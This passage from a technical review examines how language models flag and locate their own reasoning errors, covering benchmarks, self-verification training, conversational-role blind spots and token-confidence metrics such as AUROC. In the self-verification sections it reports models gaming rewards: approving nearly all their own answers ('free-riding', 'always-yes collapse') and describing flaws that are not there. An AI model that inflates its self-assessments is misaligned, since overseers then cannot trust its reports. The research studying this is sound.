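The study also gives no scores for choosing a step at random or always choosing the same step, and these baselines matter when solutions are this short. In a five-step solution with its first error at step 2, a random choice leaves a clean prefix 40% of the time, slightly more often than the weakest model did. Always choosing the same step can do better, because the reference models usually placed the first error in the earlier half of a solution. If the first error fell equally often on steps 1, 2 and 3, a model that always named step 2 would match it exactly a third of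 the time and leave a clean prefix two thirds of the time, and its distances would center on zero. With numbered steps, the eight models left a clean prefix 65.5% of the time on average. The largest models, at up to 90%, can probably locate their errors to some extent, but a fixed-position baseline would show how much.

A model was 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer when it restarted from a clean prefix as when it restarted from one containing an error. Some of that gap may come from easier problems, on which a model is better at both finding its mistake and fixing it. Restarting every answer from a random step as well would help separate the effect of a clean prefix from that of an easier problem.

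### Noticing that something is wrong

In these tests, the prompt told the model that its answer was wrong and that it had to name exactly one step. The model therefore couldn't miss the error by flagging nothing or raise a false alarm on a correct answer. Outside a test, it would first have to notice that its answer was wrong.

Samanta and colleagues tested this separately by asking each model whether its first answer was correct. The last column below is recall plus specificity minus 100, so a model that guesses at random would score about 0.

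| Model | Wrong answers it flagged (%) | Correct answers it accepted (%) | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 77 | 43 | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 42 | 91 | 33 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15 | 95 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 21 | 97 | 18 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88 | 92 | 80 |

The smallest Llama model looks much better than the largest by recall alone, but it also rejected more than half of its own correct answers. The hint that an answer is wrong matters a lot for Qwen 2.5 14B. It left a clean prefix about 70% of the time when told its answer was wrong, but it flagged only 21% of its wrong answers without being told. If it located errors equally well in the answers it flagged, it would both flag and usefully locate about 15% of its mistakes. The same calculation gives about 81% for GPT-OSS 120B.

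The results also depend on how the model is asked to check its work. In a second version of the check, the model wrote questions about the facts and calculations in its solution, answered them without seeing the solution, and compared the results. Qwen 2.5 14B now flagged 52% of its wrong answers and still accepted 90% of its correct ones. But across all eight models, recall rose only from 55% to 59%, and specificity stayed at 89%.

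The team also let models check and revise their answers up to ten times. Recall mostly rose from one round to the next, but specificity fell sharply. Overall accuracy stayed between 70% and 87%, so it barely reflected the change. The models' judgment may not have worsened, because an answer leaves the process once the model accepts it. Later rounds therefore contain mostly answers to questions on which the model has already rejected an attempt. Suppose it accepts 90 of 100 correct answers in the first round. It then revises the other ten, and if they are still correct, it may well reject them again for the same reason. Specificity would fall sharply in the second round even though the model's judgment hadn't changed. Researchers could test for a real decline by having the model judge the same set of answers in every round.

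Over the whole process, the models fixed 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at first and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, the process would raise accuracy only if more than about 27% of the first answers were wrong, and would lower it for a model that made fewer mistakes.

### Locating errors in programs

In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) used self-localization to train OLMo-3-7B on 383 medium-difficulty programming problems from LiveCodeBench. When a solution failed, the model named its first wrong step and wrote several new continuations from that point. Training then reinforced the continuations that passed more tests. For comparison, the team trained another copy that restarted from random steps.

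According to Claude Opus 4.5, about half of the steps that the trained model named were at or before the first error. In those cases, the prefix (the steps before the named one) had no errors. That rate is at most slightly better than guessing. Solutions averaged about 17 steps, and if first errors were spread evenly among them, a random choice would leave an error-free prefix 53% of the time. At least one of four new attempts succeeded 28.7% of the time when the prefix was error-free and 16.3% when it contained an error.

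The training results are better evidence that the model's choices were useful. The model reached a given pass rate two to three times as fast when it restarted from steps it had chosen as when it restarted from random ones. But the chosen steps were concentrated in the early middle of the solutions, while the random ones were spread evenly. The early middle may be a good place to restart, whatever the mistake. A stricter control would restart each solution from a position the model had chosen for a different solution, which would keep the same mix of positions but remove any information about the particular solution.

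The model gave 98% of its error locations as a step number with no written reasoning. The team left these replies out of the training data, so training rewarded the repaired programs but not the flags.

### When training rewards the report

Developers can also reward a model directly for judging its own work correctly. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, trained three Qwen 2.5 models to solve a mathematics problem and then state whether their answer was correct, all in one reply. An answer key determined the reward:

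| Answer | The model calls it correct | The model calls it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.25 |

A model can't gain from these rewards by deliberately giving a wrong answer and then admitting it, since that earns only 0.25. But the rewards do favor calling answers correct. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, calling it correct earns *p* on average and calling it incorrect earns 0.25 + 0.25*p*, so calling it correct earns more whenever *p* is above one third. A model that correctly estimated a 40% chance that its answer was right would therefore do best to call it correct.

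Early in training, the models called almost all of their answers correct. Their reward for self-assessment still rose, because more of those answers were correct. Pan and colleagues call this "free-riding". The models began to distinguish right answers from wrong ones only later, when their answers were improving more slowly. The early rise in the self-assessment score therefore didn't show that the models were getting better at recognizing their mistakes.

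The final scores also need comparing with a baseline that gives the same verdict on every problem. The next table does this for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The last column shows the baseline's accuracy when it uses whichever verdict is correct more often on that set of problems.

| Problem set | Answers that were right (%) | Accuracy of the model's verdicts (%) | Accuracy of the better constant verdict (%) |
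|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 56.8 | 81.0 | 56.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 22.4 | 81.9 | 77.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 4.6 | 91.7 | 95.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.6 | 83.1 | 69.4 |
| Minerva | 18.7 | 61.4 | 81.3 |

The model's highest score, on AIME, is below what it would have earned by always answering "incorrect". Its 81.0% on MATH500 is much better evidence that it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The averages are misleading in the same way. Verdict accuracy fell from 79.8% for the smallest model to 73.7% for the largest, which has 7 billion parameters. But the smallest model was wrong more often, so a constant verdict would have averaged 76.1% for it and 68.1% for the largest. The largest model beat that baseline by 5.6 points, and the smallest by 3.7.

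Pan's team had an answer key to catch false approval. When a model's own verdicts supply the reward, the model can earn more by approving whatever it writes, as Agolli warned. Writing better responses would also raise the reward, but ordinary training doesn't favor that over blanket approval. This can lead to what *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls "always-yes collapse", in which the model approves almost everything and the reward no longer helps it improve. Self-assessment of this kind made performance on the task itself worse unless the training included something to counteract the drift toward approval.

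A model can score a proof correctly and still describe flaws that aren't there. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to check mathematical proofs by describing any problems and then giving a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward depended on how close the score was to a human expert's, so the model could invent flaws without penalty if the score was right. To prevent this, the team trained a second model to check whether the described problems were real and justified the score, and made its rating part of the reward. The average quality of the descriptions rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The score alone therefore could not have shown whether the model had found the real flaws. However, the second model also produced the 0.96 rating, so some of the increase may come from the first model learning to write descriptions that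 the second rates highly.

The team then trained a model to write proofs and assess them itself. Before this training, it tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the checking model easily found flaws. The new reward weighted the proof at 0.76 and the assessment at 0.24. If a proof had a fatal error, the model earned nothing for giving it a perfect score, but up to 0.24 for accurately reporting the error. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earned 1, so the model gained most by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finished.

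Shao and colleagues report that the trained model typically identified the real flaws in its proofs of competition problems it didn't fully solve. When it wrote 32 proofs of a problem and picked the one it scored highest, the checking model also rated that proof better than average. But the trained model started from a copy of the checking model's parameters, so the two may well miss the same mistakes. A stronger test would measure precision and recall against flaws that human experts marked in proofs kept out of training.

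## The same mistake shown as the model's own or as someone else's

A model that doesn't flag a wrong step may be unable to tell that the step is wrong, or it may be able to tell but not say so. Both cases lower recall, the share of wrong units that the model flags, by the same amount. The budget example contains the false step 120 × 3 = 320, which most models would surely reject if asked about that multiplication alone. If such a model checks its own budget and flags nothing, we learn little about whether it can multiply.

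Researchers can separate the two explanations by showing a model the same mistake twice and changing only who appears to have written it. A chat model reads a conversation as a series of messages, each labelled with its source, such as the user, the model or a tool. An experimenter can put "120 × 3 = 320" in the model's own turn and let it continue, or put the same equation in the user's message and let the model reply. A model that corrects the user's version but not its own must have been able to correct the mistake.

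### A blind spot in the model's own turn

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) made this comparison at three levels of complexity. The simplest set has 286 questions such as "What is the answer of 1 + 1?", each followed by a wrong answer. The second has 1,313 grade-school word problems with solutions, each containing a mistake inserted by GPT-4.1. The third has 448 harder mathematics problems, with mistakes that another language model actually made.

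The blind-spot rate compares how often a model recovers in the two conditions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the mistake in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of problems on which the model reaches the right final answer despite the mistake. If a model recovers from 80 of 100 mistakes in the user's message and 20 of the same 100 in its own turn, its blind spot rate is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. A model that does equally well in both conditions scores 0, and one that does better when the mistake is in its own turn gets a negative score. If a model never recovers from the user's mistakes, Tsui sets the rate to 0.

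The average was 64.5% for 14 models that had not been trained to write out long reasoning before answering. The table shows their average accuracy. For the last column, Tsui added "Wait" after the mistake in the model's turn and let the model continue.

| Problem set | Mistake in user's message (%) | Mistake in model's turn (%) | Mistake in model's turn, then "Wait" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
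| Word problems | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word contains no information about what the mistake is, so the models must already have been able to solve most of these problems. But it also suggests that something is wrong, and every item in the benchmark contains a mistake. To find out whether "Wait" helps models recognize errors or just makes them try again, a researcher would also have to add it to correct answers and count how many the models make wrong.

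Tsui also produced corrections by changing a model's hidden states. Tsui took the average difference between the hidden states when the mistake is in the model's turn and when it is in the user's message, then subtracted it to move the model toward the second state. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on word problems with a mistake in the model's turn from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%. Random changes of the same size never raised it above 3%. Accuracy was 65.2% with the mistake in the user's message, so the subtraction recovered about half of the difference.

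One likely cause of the blind spot is training data. In several common datasets for training chat models, the median example contains no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170 correction words. Models with reasoning training had small or negative blind spots. Qwen3-14B can run with or without extended reasoning on the same parameters. When the mistake was in its own turn, its average accuracy was 84.3% with extended reasoning and 11.7% without. Adding "Wait" raised the accuracy without extended reasoning to 86.8%.

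Some of the blind spot may come from the layout of the conversation. On the simple questions, the model's turn already holds a complete answer, and in Tsui's example the model stops there. A user's message calls for a reply, which gives the model another chance to answer. Since the label and the position in the conversation change together, Tsui limits the conclusion to conversational role rather than authorship.

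The blind spot measure can also improve when accuracy drops on mistakes in the user's message. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 pieces of reasoning that included corrections, which cut its blind spot by 76%. On word problems, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the mistake was in the model's own turn, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when it was in the user's message. If the latter had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot on that set would have been 44% instead of 35%.

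A similar gap appears when models use software tools. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?*, built ReflecTool-Bench from 968 conversations in which a model calls on 88 tools, with mistakes inserted on the user's or the assistant's side. The 12 models tested did much worse at detecting and repairing their own earlier mistakes than at diagnosing errors in other parties' conversations. These tasks are less closely matched than Tsui's two conditions because only the first requires a repair, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to whose mistake it was.

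### Mistakes the model really made

An inserted mistake is one that the model might never have made. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had another model alter a detail in the opening of a solution, then let the tested model finish it. Llama 3.3 70B solved 96% of grade-school problems when nothing was altered, 43% when its own opening was altered, and 46% when the altered opening came from a different model. For six of the seven models, accuracy differed by less than five percentage points between their own openings and another model's. Silver and colleagues warn that their alterations may be unusually easy to spot.

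Tsui tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on real mistakes they had made and left in their answers. Accuracy in the model's own turn is therefore zero by construction, so the blind-spot formula is not useful here. When the mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the test.

Qwen2.5 7B recovered from 89.5% of the mistakes inserted into word problems when they came from the user, but from only 6.4% of its own mistakes on another set of mathematics problems. Those problems were harder, but leaving out the two competition-level sources raises the figure only to 12.5%. Tsui treats the share of mistakes corrected as a minimum for the share that the model had the knowledge to catch. That minimum may be slightly too high, since a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck. The uncorrected mistakes could reflect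 a lack of knowledge or a failure to report what the model knew, but for small models on hard problems, lack of knowledge seems the likelier explanation for most of them.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that presentation affects judgments of real mistakes. Models wrote patches for real software problems and rated each patch's correctness, while the software's own tests determined which patches worked. When GPT-5 rated its patches in a new conversation, where they appeared in the user's message, its ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC was 0.92 when it rated a patch in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same response.

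AUROC fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones; a uniform increase would have left it unchanged. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same formats, its AUROC stayed at 0.99, so the format alone doesn't explain the fall. Simply telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect in a related test on insecure code, typically moving average ratings by less than half a point out of ten. These ratings are of whole patches, so they don't show whether GPT-5 also became worse at finding the faulty line.

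One small experiment that did score flags found little difference. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 programs, documents and scripts it had written, with 150 errors inserted across them. The model's F1 was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% with the full history of the original session, a difference that chance could easily explain. Recall was slightly lower in the fresh session. However, the records contain no raw model output, and Song discarded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files.

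### Right answers without a flag

*The Self-Correction Illusion* measures whether a model ever flags an error, which Tsui's accuracy scores don't show. The researchers added a wrong claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", to a model's reasoning and let it continue for two turns. They kept the problems on which it failed to correct the claim, then told it to audit its reasoning and identify any wrong intermediate result.

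In the baseline, the claim appeared only in the model's reasoning. In four other conditions, an identical copy also appeared just before the instruction, as a user message, a user message beginning with "Wait", calculator output, or a system message labelled as memory. Qwen2.5 72B, also one of the tested models, judged whether each reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

The experiment covered 12 combinations of a model and a type of problem, with 30 problems in each. In 10 of them, at least one kind of copy significantly raised the rate of explicit correction, and the most effective kind raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine of the 10 remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The largest gain was on logic puzzles, where Llama 3.3 70B never named the mistake in the baseline but did so 93% of the time when a user message repeated it.

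Effects were weaker in reasoning models, which more often named the mistake without help. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B did so 77% of the time in the baseline and did not improve significantly. Qwen3-30B started at 53%, and only the memory message raised its rate significantly, by 30 points. DeepSeek-R1 named the mistake in all 57 of its trials, whatever the condition.

The researchers also checked final answers on the arithmetic problems for two of the models:

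| Model | Where the wrong claim appears | Names the mistake (%) | Right final answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Reasoning only | 16.7 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Reasoning and memory message | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Reasoning only | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Reasoning and calculator output | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Reasoning and memory message | 86.7 | 56.7 |

In the baseline, Llama reached the right answer 70% of the time without once naming the mistake. The memory message greatly improved recall, making Llama name the mistake in most cases, but it may not have affected the final answers. Llama gave fewer right answers with the message, though that drop could be chance.

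If a model gives the right answer without mentioning the mistake, that doesn't prove it noticed the mistake either, since it may just have solved the problem again. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, tried to distinguish these possibilities. They inserted arithmetic errors into the reasoning of three DeepSeek R1 models and a small Qwen3 model. In one case, the reasoning contained the error "3+4=6" and concluded with $20, but the model gave the correct final answer, $18. On grade-school problems, between 55% and 78% of the R1 models' runs followed this pattern, and fewer than 6% corrected the error in the reasoning itself. The Qwen3 model corrected 43% of the errors in its reasoning.

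The pattern held on unpublished problems, which the models couldn't have memorized. It also held when the team hid the question and showed the models only the faulty reasoning. The second result counts against the idea that the models ignored the reasoning and solved the problem from scratch, although the reasoning may have repeated enough of the question for them to do so.

The models rarely recovered silently from their own mistakes. Phan and colleagues report a rate of 1.9% for the 8-billion-parameter R1 model on grade-school problems and below 1% in every other case, but these are shares of all runs, most of which had no mistake to recover from. The 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of runs, so it recovered silently from about 11% of its wrong conclusions. For the other models and problems, that share was between 0% and 9%. With inserted errors,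 the R1 models recovered silently from at least 55% of wrong conclusions on the same kind of problem. Tests with inserted errors therefore seem to greatly overstate how often a model silently recovers from its own mistakes.

### Pointing to the mistake

Repeating a claim also shows the model where to look. In the baseline of *The Self-Correction Illusion*, the model has to search all its reasoning for a mistake, while in the other conditions a message singles out the wrong claim, so the model only has to check that statement.

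The researchers tested this by repeating the claim inside Qwen2.5 72B's own reasoning. The model then named the mistake 23% of the time, compared with 17% in the baseline and 70% with the memory message. Repetition alone is therefore not enough, but a separate message may also make the claim stand out more than a second copy in the reasoning does. Setting the copy apart with only brackets raised the rate to 33%.

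The wording of the label also mattered. In the main experiment, a system message named the mistake's source as "memory", and the rate was 70%. It fell to 63% with "retrieved", 50% with "note", and 30% with a nonsense word. This counts somewhat against the view that an outside source is what matters, because the message with the nonsense label also came from outside the model's reasoning but did no better than brackets.

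The size of the effect also depended on the wording of the audit instruction. Across five versions, the memory message's advantage ranged from 7 to 53 points, and the main experiment used the version with the largest advantage. The smallest came from an instruction to "point out any wrong intermediate value by name", which raised the baseline to 33% and left the memory message at 40%. Some of the models' silence may therefore have been due to unclear instructions about how explicit to be. With 30 problems, each reply is worth 3.3 points, and a rerun of Qwen's baseline with the original wording gave 30% instead of 17%, so the direction of the main result is much more secure than its size.

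The most important missing control is a set of correct claims. The researchers repeated only wrong claims, so a model that rejected everything in a memory message would have scored 100%. They note that they didn't measure how often models reject correct claims shown this way. The gains in explicit correction could therefore come partly from models objecting more readily to any claim.

### What a missed flag says about knowledge

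Low recall shows that a model failed to report its mistakes under one set of conditions. The model may still have the knowledge to recognize them, since it may reject the same words when they appear somewhere else. A lack of knowledge becomes a more likely explanation if the model also misses the mistake in a user's message, fails when asked about that step directly, and can't solve the problem from scratch. Even then, a different instruction might lead it to correct the mistake.

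High recall is evidence of knowledge only if the model does not also flag correct units. For the school budget, a fair comparison would put all ten steps in the model's turn in one condition and in the user's message in the other, with the same instruction to flag any wrong step. In both conditions, the model would have to find step 4 itself, and flags on correct steps would count against it. If recall were higher in the second condition and specificity were the same, the model could evidently distinguish more wrong steps from right ones than its flags in the first condition suggested. This would not establish privileged access, because another model reading the same budget might do just as well.

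## Token confidence and AUROC

A model that never flags a mistake may still have given the wrong token a low probability. But token confidence measures how likely a token is to come next, not whether a statement is true.

### From probabilities to a score

The simplest score for a token is the probability the model gave it. Researchers often take the negative logarithm, which turns a low probability into a high error score. A probability of 0.9 becomes 0.11, and 0.35 becomes 1.05.

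Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over all the tokens it could have written:

entropy = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*), summed over every token *v* in the vocabulary

If the model gives four tokens a probability of 0.25 each, the entropy is 1.39. If it gives one token 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. Entropy doesn't depend on which token is sampled, so it is still 0.17 when the sampled token has a probability of only 0.01.

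Most units are longer than one token, so evaluators have to combine the token scores. Suppose six words in a row have confidences of 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.62, which doesn't show where confidence is low. The minimum picks out the second word. *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) averages each pair of neighboring words and keeps the lowest average. Here that is 0.4, for the fourth and fifth words, because the second word's high-scoring neighbors raise both of its pairs to 0.55. The method is meant to ignore a single low score but detect a longer dip.

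Averaging token probabilities can also hide a model's uncertainty about a word. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model splits a word into several tokens, it is more certain of the later tokens than of the first. If the three tokens of a wrong name have probabilities of 0.3, 0.98 and 0.99, their average is 0.76, even though the model was unsure which name to write.

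### Many good wordings and confident falsehoods

*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a choice of wording can look like an error when judged by token probability. In a puzzle about footballers who swap positions, the model wrongly placed Claire at left midfielder instead of right midfielder, giving "left" a probability of 0.773 and "right" 0.222. It later began its last sentence with "At", which had a probability of 0.252, though "After" (0.222) and "Now" (0.173) would have led to the same conclusion. A detector that flagged the less likely of "left" and "At" would have flagged the harmless "At" and missed the error.

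To separate such cases, the team made small random changes to the numbers that represent the preceding text and measured how each token's probability changed. The probability of "at" hardly changed, but in one case "left" fell to 0.696 and "right" rose to 0.295. The team then tested several scores on wrong responses to math and logic problems, using 300 responses of each kind from each of three models. Flagging the 10% of steps with the least likely tokens caught the first wrong step 15% to 27% of the time, compared with about 10% for flagging steps at random. Entropy did about as well as token probability, and the best version of the team's own method caught the step 34% to 45% of the time. This tests localization directly because it compares steps within a single response, and token confidence alone locates errors only weakly.

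A model can also assign a high probability to a falsehood that it has learned well or that fits the surrounding text. Qiao's team found an example in RAGTruth, a dataset of responses that models wrote from supplied documents, in which people marked the unsupported passages. When asked how to bake hard-boiled eggs, a model gave oven instructions that were not in its documents. The response's risk score was near the lowest 1% for that task, and the model was least confident about the words "Based on", which were unrelated to the mistake.

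Token confidence largely fails to detect such errors. Qiao and colleagues called a wrong response highly confident if its average confidence was at least that of the median correct response. They set the threshold for each score so that it flagged 10% of correct responses. The score based on the lowest-confidence pair of words flagged 9.4% of the highly confident wrong responses, and the score based on the lowest-confidence token flagged 3.6%, both below the 10% rate for correct responses.

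Some evidence is more favorable. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that entropy rises where a reasoning error begins and is higher on average in invalid segments than in valid ones. But averages can differ significantly even when most individual scores overlap. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses related measures of uncertainty and gives an example in which the first visible error coincided with just one of the peaks in uncertainty. The largest peaks came at the opening of the text and at the heading "Final Answer".

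### Counting pairs

AUROC measures how well a score ranks wrong units above right ones. Suppose the Darwin answer had a second mistake, with On the Origin of Species dated 1861 instead of 1859, and an evaluator scored these six tokens:

| Token | Label | Probability | Error score (1 − probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831 | right | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1839 | wrong | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| and | right | 0.30 | 0.70 |
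| published | right | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Species | right | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1861 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Two wrong tokens and four right ones make eight pairs. The token "1839" has a higher error score than every right token except "and", which gives three correctly ranked pairs. The token "1861" scores higher than only "Species" and ties with "1831", which adds 1.5, counting the tie as half. AUROC is therefore 4.5/8, or 0.56, only slightly better than chance.

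AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, an evaluator lowers the threshold for flagging a unit as wrong step by step and plots recall against the false-positive rate, which is the share of right units flagged. If each wrong unit is paired with each right unit, the area under the curve equals the share of pairs in which the wrong unit has the higher error score, counting ties as half.

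AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Replacing each of the model's probabilities *p* with 0.9 + *p*/10 would make the model look far more confident, since they would all lie between 0.9 and 1, but their order and the AUROC wouldn't change. AUROC therefore can't show whether tokens with a probability of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Perplexity, a common measure of a model's average uncertainty, is the exponential of the mean negative log-probability, so the two produce the same order and have the same AUROC.

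Rescaling is harmless only if it comes after the token scores are combined. Qiao's team replaced the ordinary average of each word pair with the geometric mean, which amounts to averaging the logarithms. On RAGTruth, the AUROC for detecting responses with unsupported text fell from 0.59 to 0.38, because a single very unlikely word could dominate its pair.

### A high score with no localization

An evaluator with many answers must decide whether to compare tokens across them. Pooled AUROC compares all tokens, regardless of which answer they come from. Within-answer AUROC compares tokens only with others in the same answer, then averages the results across answers.

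Suppose answer A has 40 wrong tokens out of 100 and answer B has 2 out of 100. A detector gives every token in A the same high error score and every token in B the same low one.

| Wrong token from | Right token from | Number of pairs | Pairs won, with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 40 × 60 = 2,400 | 1,200 |
| A | B | 40 × 98 = 3,920 | 3,920 |
| B | A | 2 × 60 = 120 | 0 |
| B | B | 2 × 98 = 196 | 98 |
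| Total | | 6,636 | 5,218 |

Pooled AUROC is 5,218/6,636, or 0.79. Within-answer AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison inside an answer is a tie. The detector identifies the worse answer but not which of its tokens are wrong.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses the relationship as a formula, originally for attempts grouped by problem:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUROC between groups

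Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same group, and the within-group AUROC gives each pair equal weight. In the example, λ is 0.39 and the AUROC between answers is 0.97. With hundreds of answers, λ is usually tiny, so the pooled score hardly depends on comparisons within the same answer.

When whole solutions are scored, pooling them across questions can raise AUROC substantially. Zhou and colleagues collected many solutions to each question from five models. On average, 99% of the pairs of one right and one wrong solution came from different questions. Their best confidence score had an AUROC of 0.58 on pairs from the same question, 0.80 on pairs from different questions, and 0.80 on all pairs pooled. Bulut reached a pooled AUROC of 0.873 on DeepSeek-R1's solutions without reading them, by scoring each solution by the success rate of the model's other attempts at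 the same problem.

Pooling different tasks has the same effect. The next table gives AUROCs from Qiao's team for detecting which of 899 RAGTruth responses contained unsupported text.

| Score for the response | Question answering | Summarization | Describing data | All tasks pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Least confident word | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
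| Least confident pair of words | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Least confident sentence | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The sentence score does better on the pooled responses than on any single task, so much of its 0.67 must come from ranking the tasks by difficulty. The score for the least confident word does worse on the pooled responses than on any task. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that pooling can even reverse the order of two methods, and links the problem to Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups erases or reverses a trend found within them.

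Within-answer AUROC is the better measure of localization, but it is undefined for an answer with no mistakes, so it cannot measure false alarms on correct answers. It also gives an answer with one wrong token the same weight as an answer with forty, although the AUROC for the answer with one is much noisier. Evaluators therefore need to report how many answers they left out and check false alarms on correct answers separately.

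### Predicting whether a short answer is right

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, show how well token confidence can work when localization is not the goal. They asked three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 1,000 questions from PopQA and 1,000 from TriviaQA. For each answer, they found the first token with content, skipping punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", and computed the entropy over the 100 most likely tokens at that position. They divided the entropy by its maximum possible value and subtracted the result from 1 to get a confidence score.

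The score predicted whether the answer was right with an average AUROC of 0.82. A method that takes much more compute, generating ten more answers and checking how many agree in meaning with the original, reached 0.79. For a question like "Who wrote Hamlet?", the first token nearly determines the answer, so uncertainty about the answer appears in the probabilities for that token.

But each question supplies only one score, so every pair compares two different questions and λ is zero. The result shows that the models tended to be less certain on questions they got wrong, perhaps because those questions were about more obscure subjects. It can't show which part of a longer answer is wrong. The first token of the Darwin answer is "Darwin", which is correct and carries no information about the mistake in 1839. Gabriel and Wang limit their claim to short factual answers and don't expect the score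 to detect falsehoods that the model states with high confidence.

### When mistakes are rare

A detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 2% of tokens are wrong, and a detector finds 70% of them at a false-positive rate of 10%. In 1,000 tokens, it flags 14 of the 20 wrong ones and 98 of the 980 right ones, so its precision is 12.5%. If 40% of the tokens were wrong, the same detector would flag 280 wrong tokens and 60 right ones, and its precision would be 82%. Its AUROC is 0.80 in both cases, treating each token as either flagged or unflagged.

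A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls, and the area under it is called AUPRC or average precision. The calculation leaves out correct units that the detector doesn't flag, so a large number of them can't make false alarms look rare. This makes the curve a better summary than the ROC curve when mistakes are rare and someone has to check every flag.

AUROC is easier to compare between datasets with different base rates, because a random score always gets about 0.5. A random score's AUPRC is about equal to the base rate, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without knowing the base rate. In Qiao's data-description task, scoring each response by its least confident pair of words gave an AUPRC of 0.83 but an AUROC of 0.49. This score ranked responses no better than chance, and its AUPRC was high presumably because most responses in that task contained unsupported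 text.

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, report both measures for 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They divided the text into 18,785 short units, such as a name, a date or a preposition, and labelled 15% as wrong. Using probabilities from Llama 3 8B, token probability and entropy both had an AUROC of 0.57, with AUPRCs of 0.17 and 0.18 respectively. At the threshold that gave the best F1, token probability had a precision of 0.18, a recall of 0.74 and an F1 of 0.29. That F1 is barely above the 0.26 that a detector would get by flagging every unit.

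This is weak evidence about self-knowledge, because it uses the probabilities Llama assigned to ChatGPT's text. ChatGPT's own probabilities might have been more informative. The team tested 17 models in Llama's role and found that the choice of score usually mattered more than the choice of model.

### The first wrong token and the ones that follow

Such low scores may be partly because a model's uncertainty rises only at the start of a mistake. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) took RAGTruth responses by Mistral 7B and three Llama 2 models and recomputed the probabilities behind each token. They grouped the tokens in unsupported passages by position and compared each group with the tokens outside those passages. For first tokens, entropy had an AUROC close to 0.8 with every model. For later tokens, every score they tried had an AUROC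 only slightly above 0.5.

This fits the way models compute probabilities, since each token's probability depends on the preceding text. A model asked who wrote The Malay Archipelago may give "Charles" a low probability, but once it has written "Charles", it gives "Darwin" a much higher one, though both names are wrong.

Snel and Oh also computed AUROC separately within each response, which is closer to a test of localization. The average pattern was the same, but the first-token scores varied widely, so entropy evidently picked out the start of an unsupported passage well in some responses and poorly in others.

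The comparison may also overstate how well scores on the first tokens detect errors. These tokens often begin a new phrase, where a model has many options whether or not it is about to make a mistake, while the supported text includes word endings and punctuation, which are easy to predict. A stricter test would compare the first token of an unsupported name with the first token of a supported one in the same response. The near-chance results for later tokens may also be slightly too high, because the researchers reversed any score whose AUROC averaged below 0.5 across positions.

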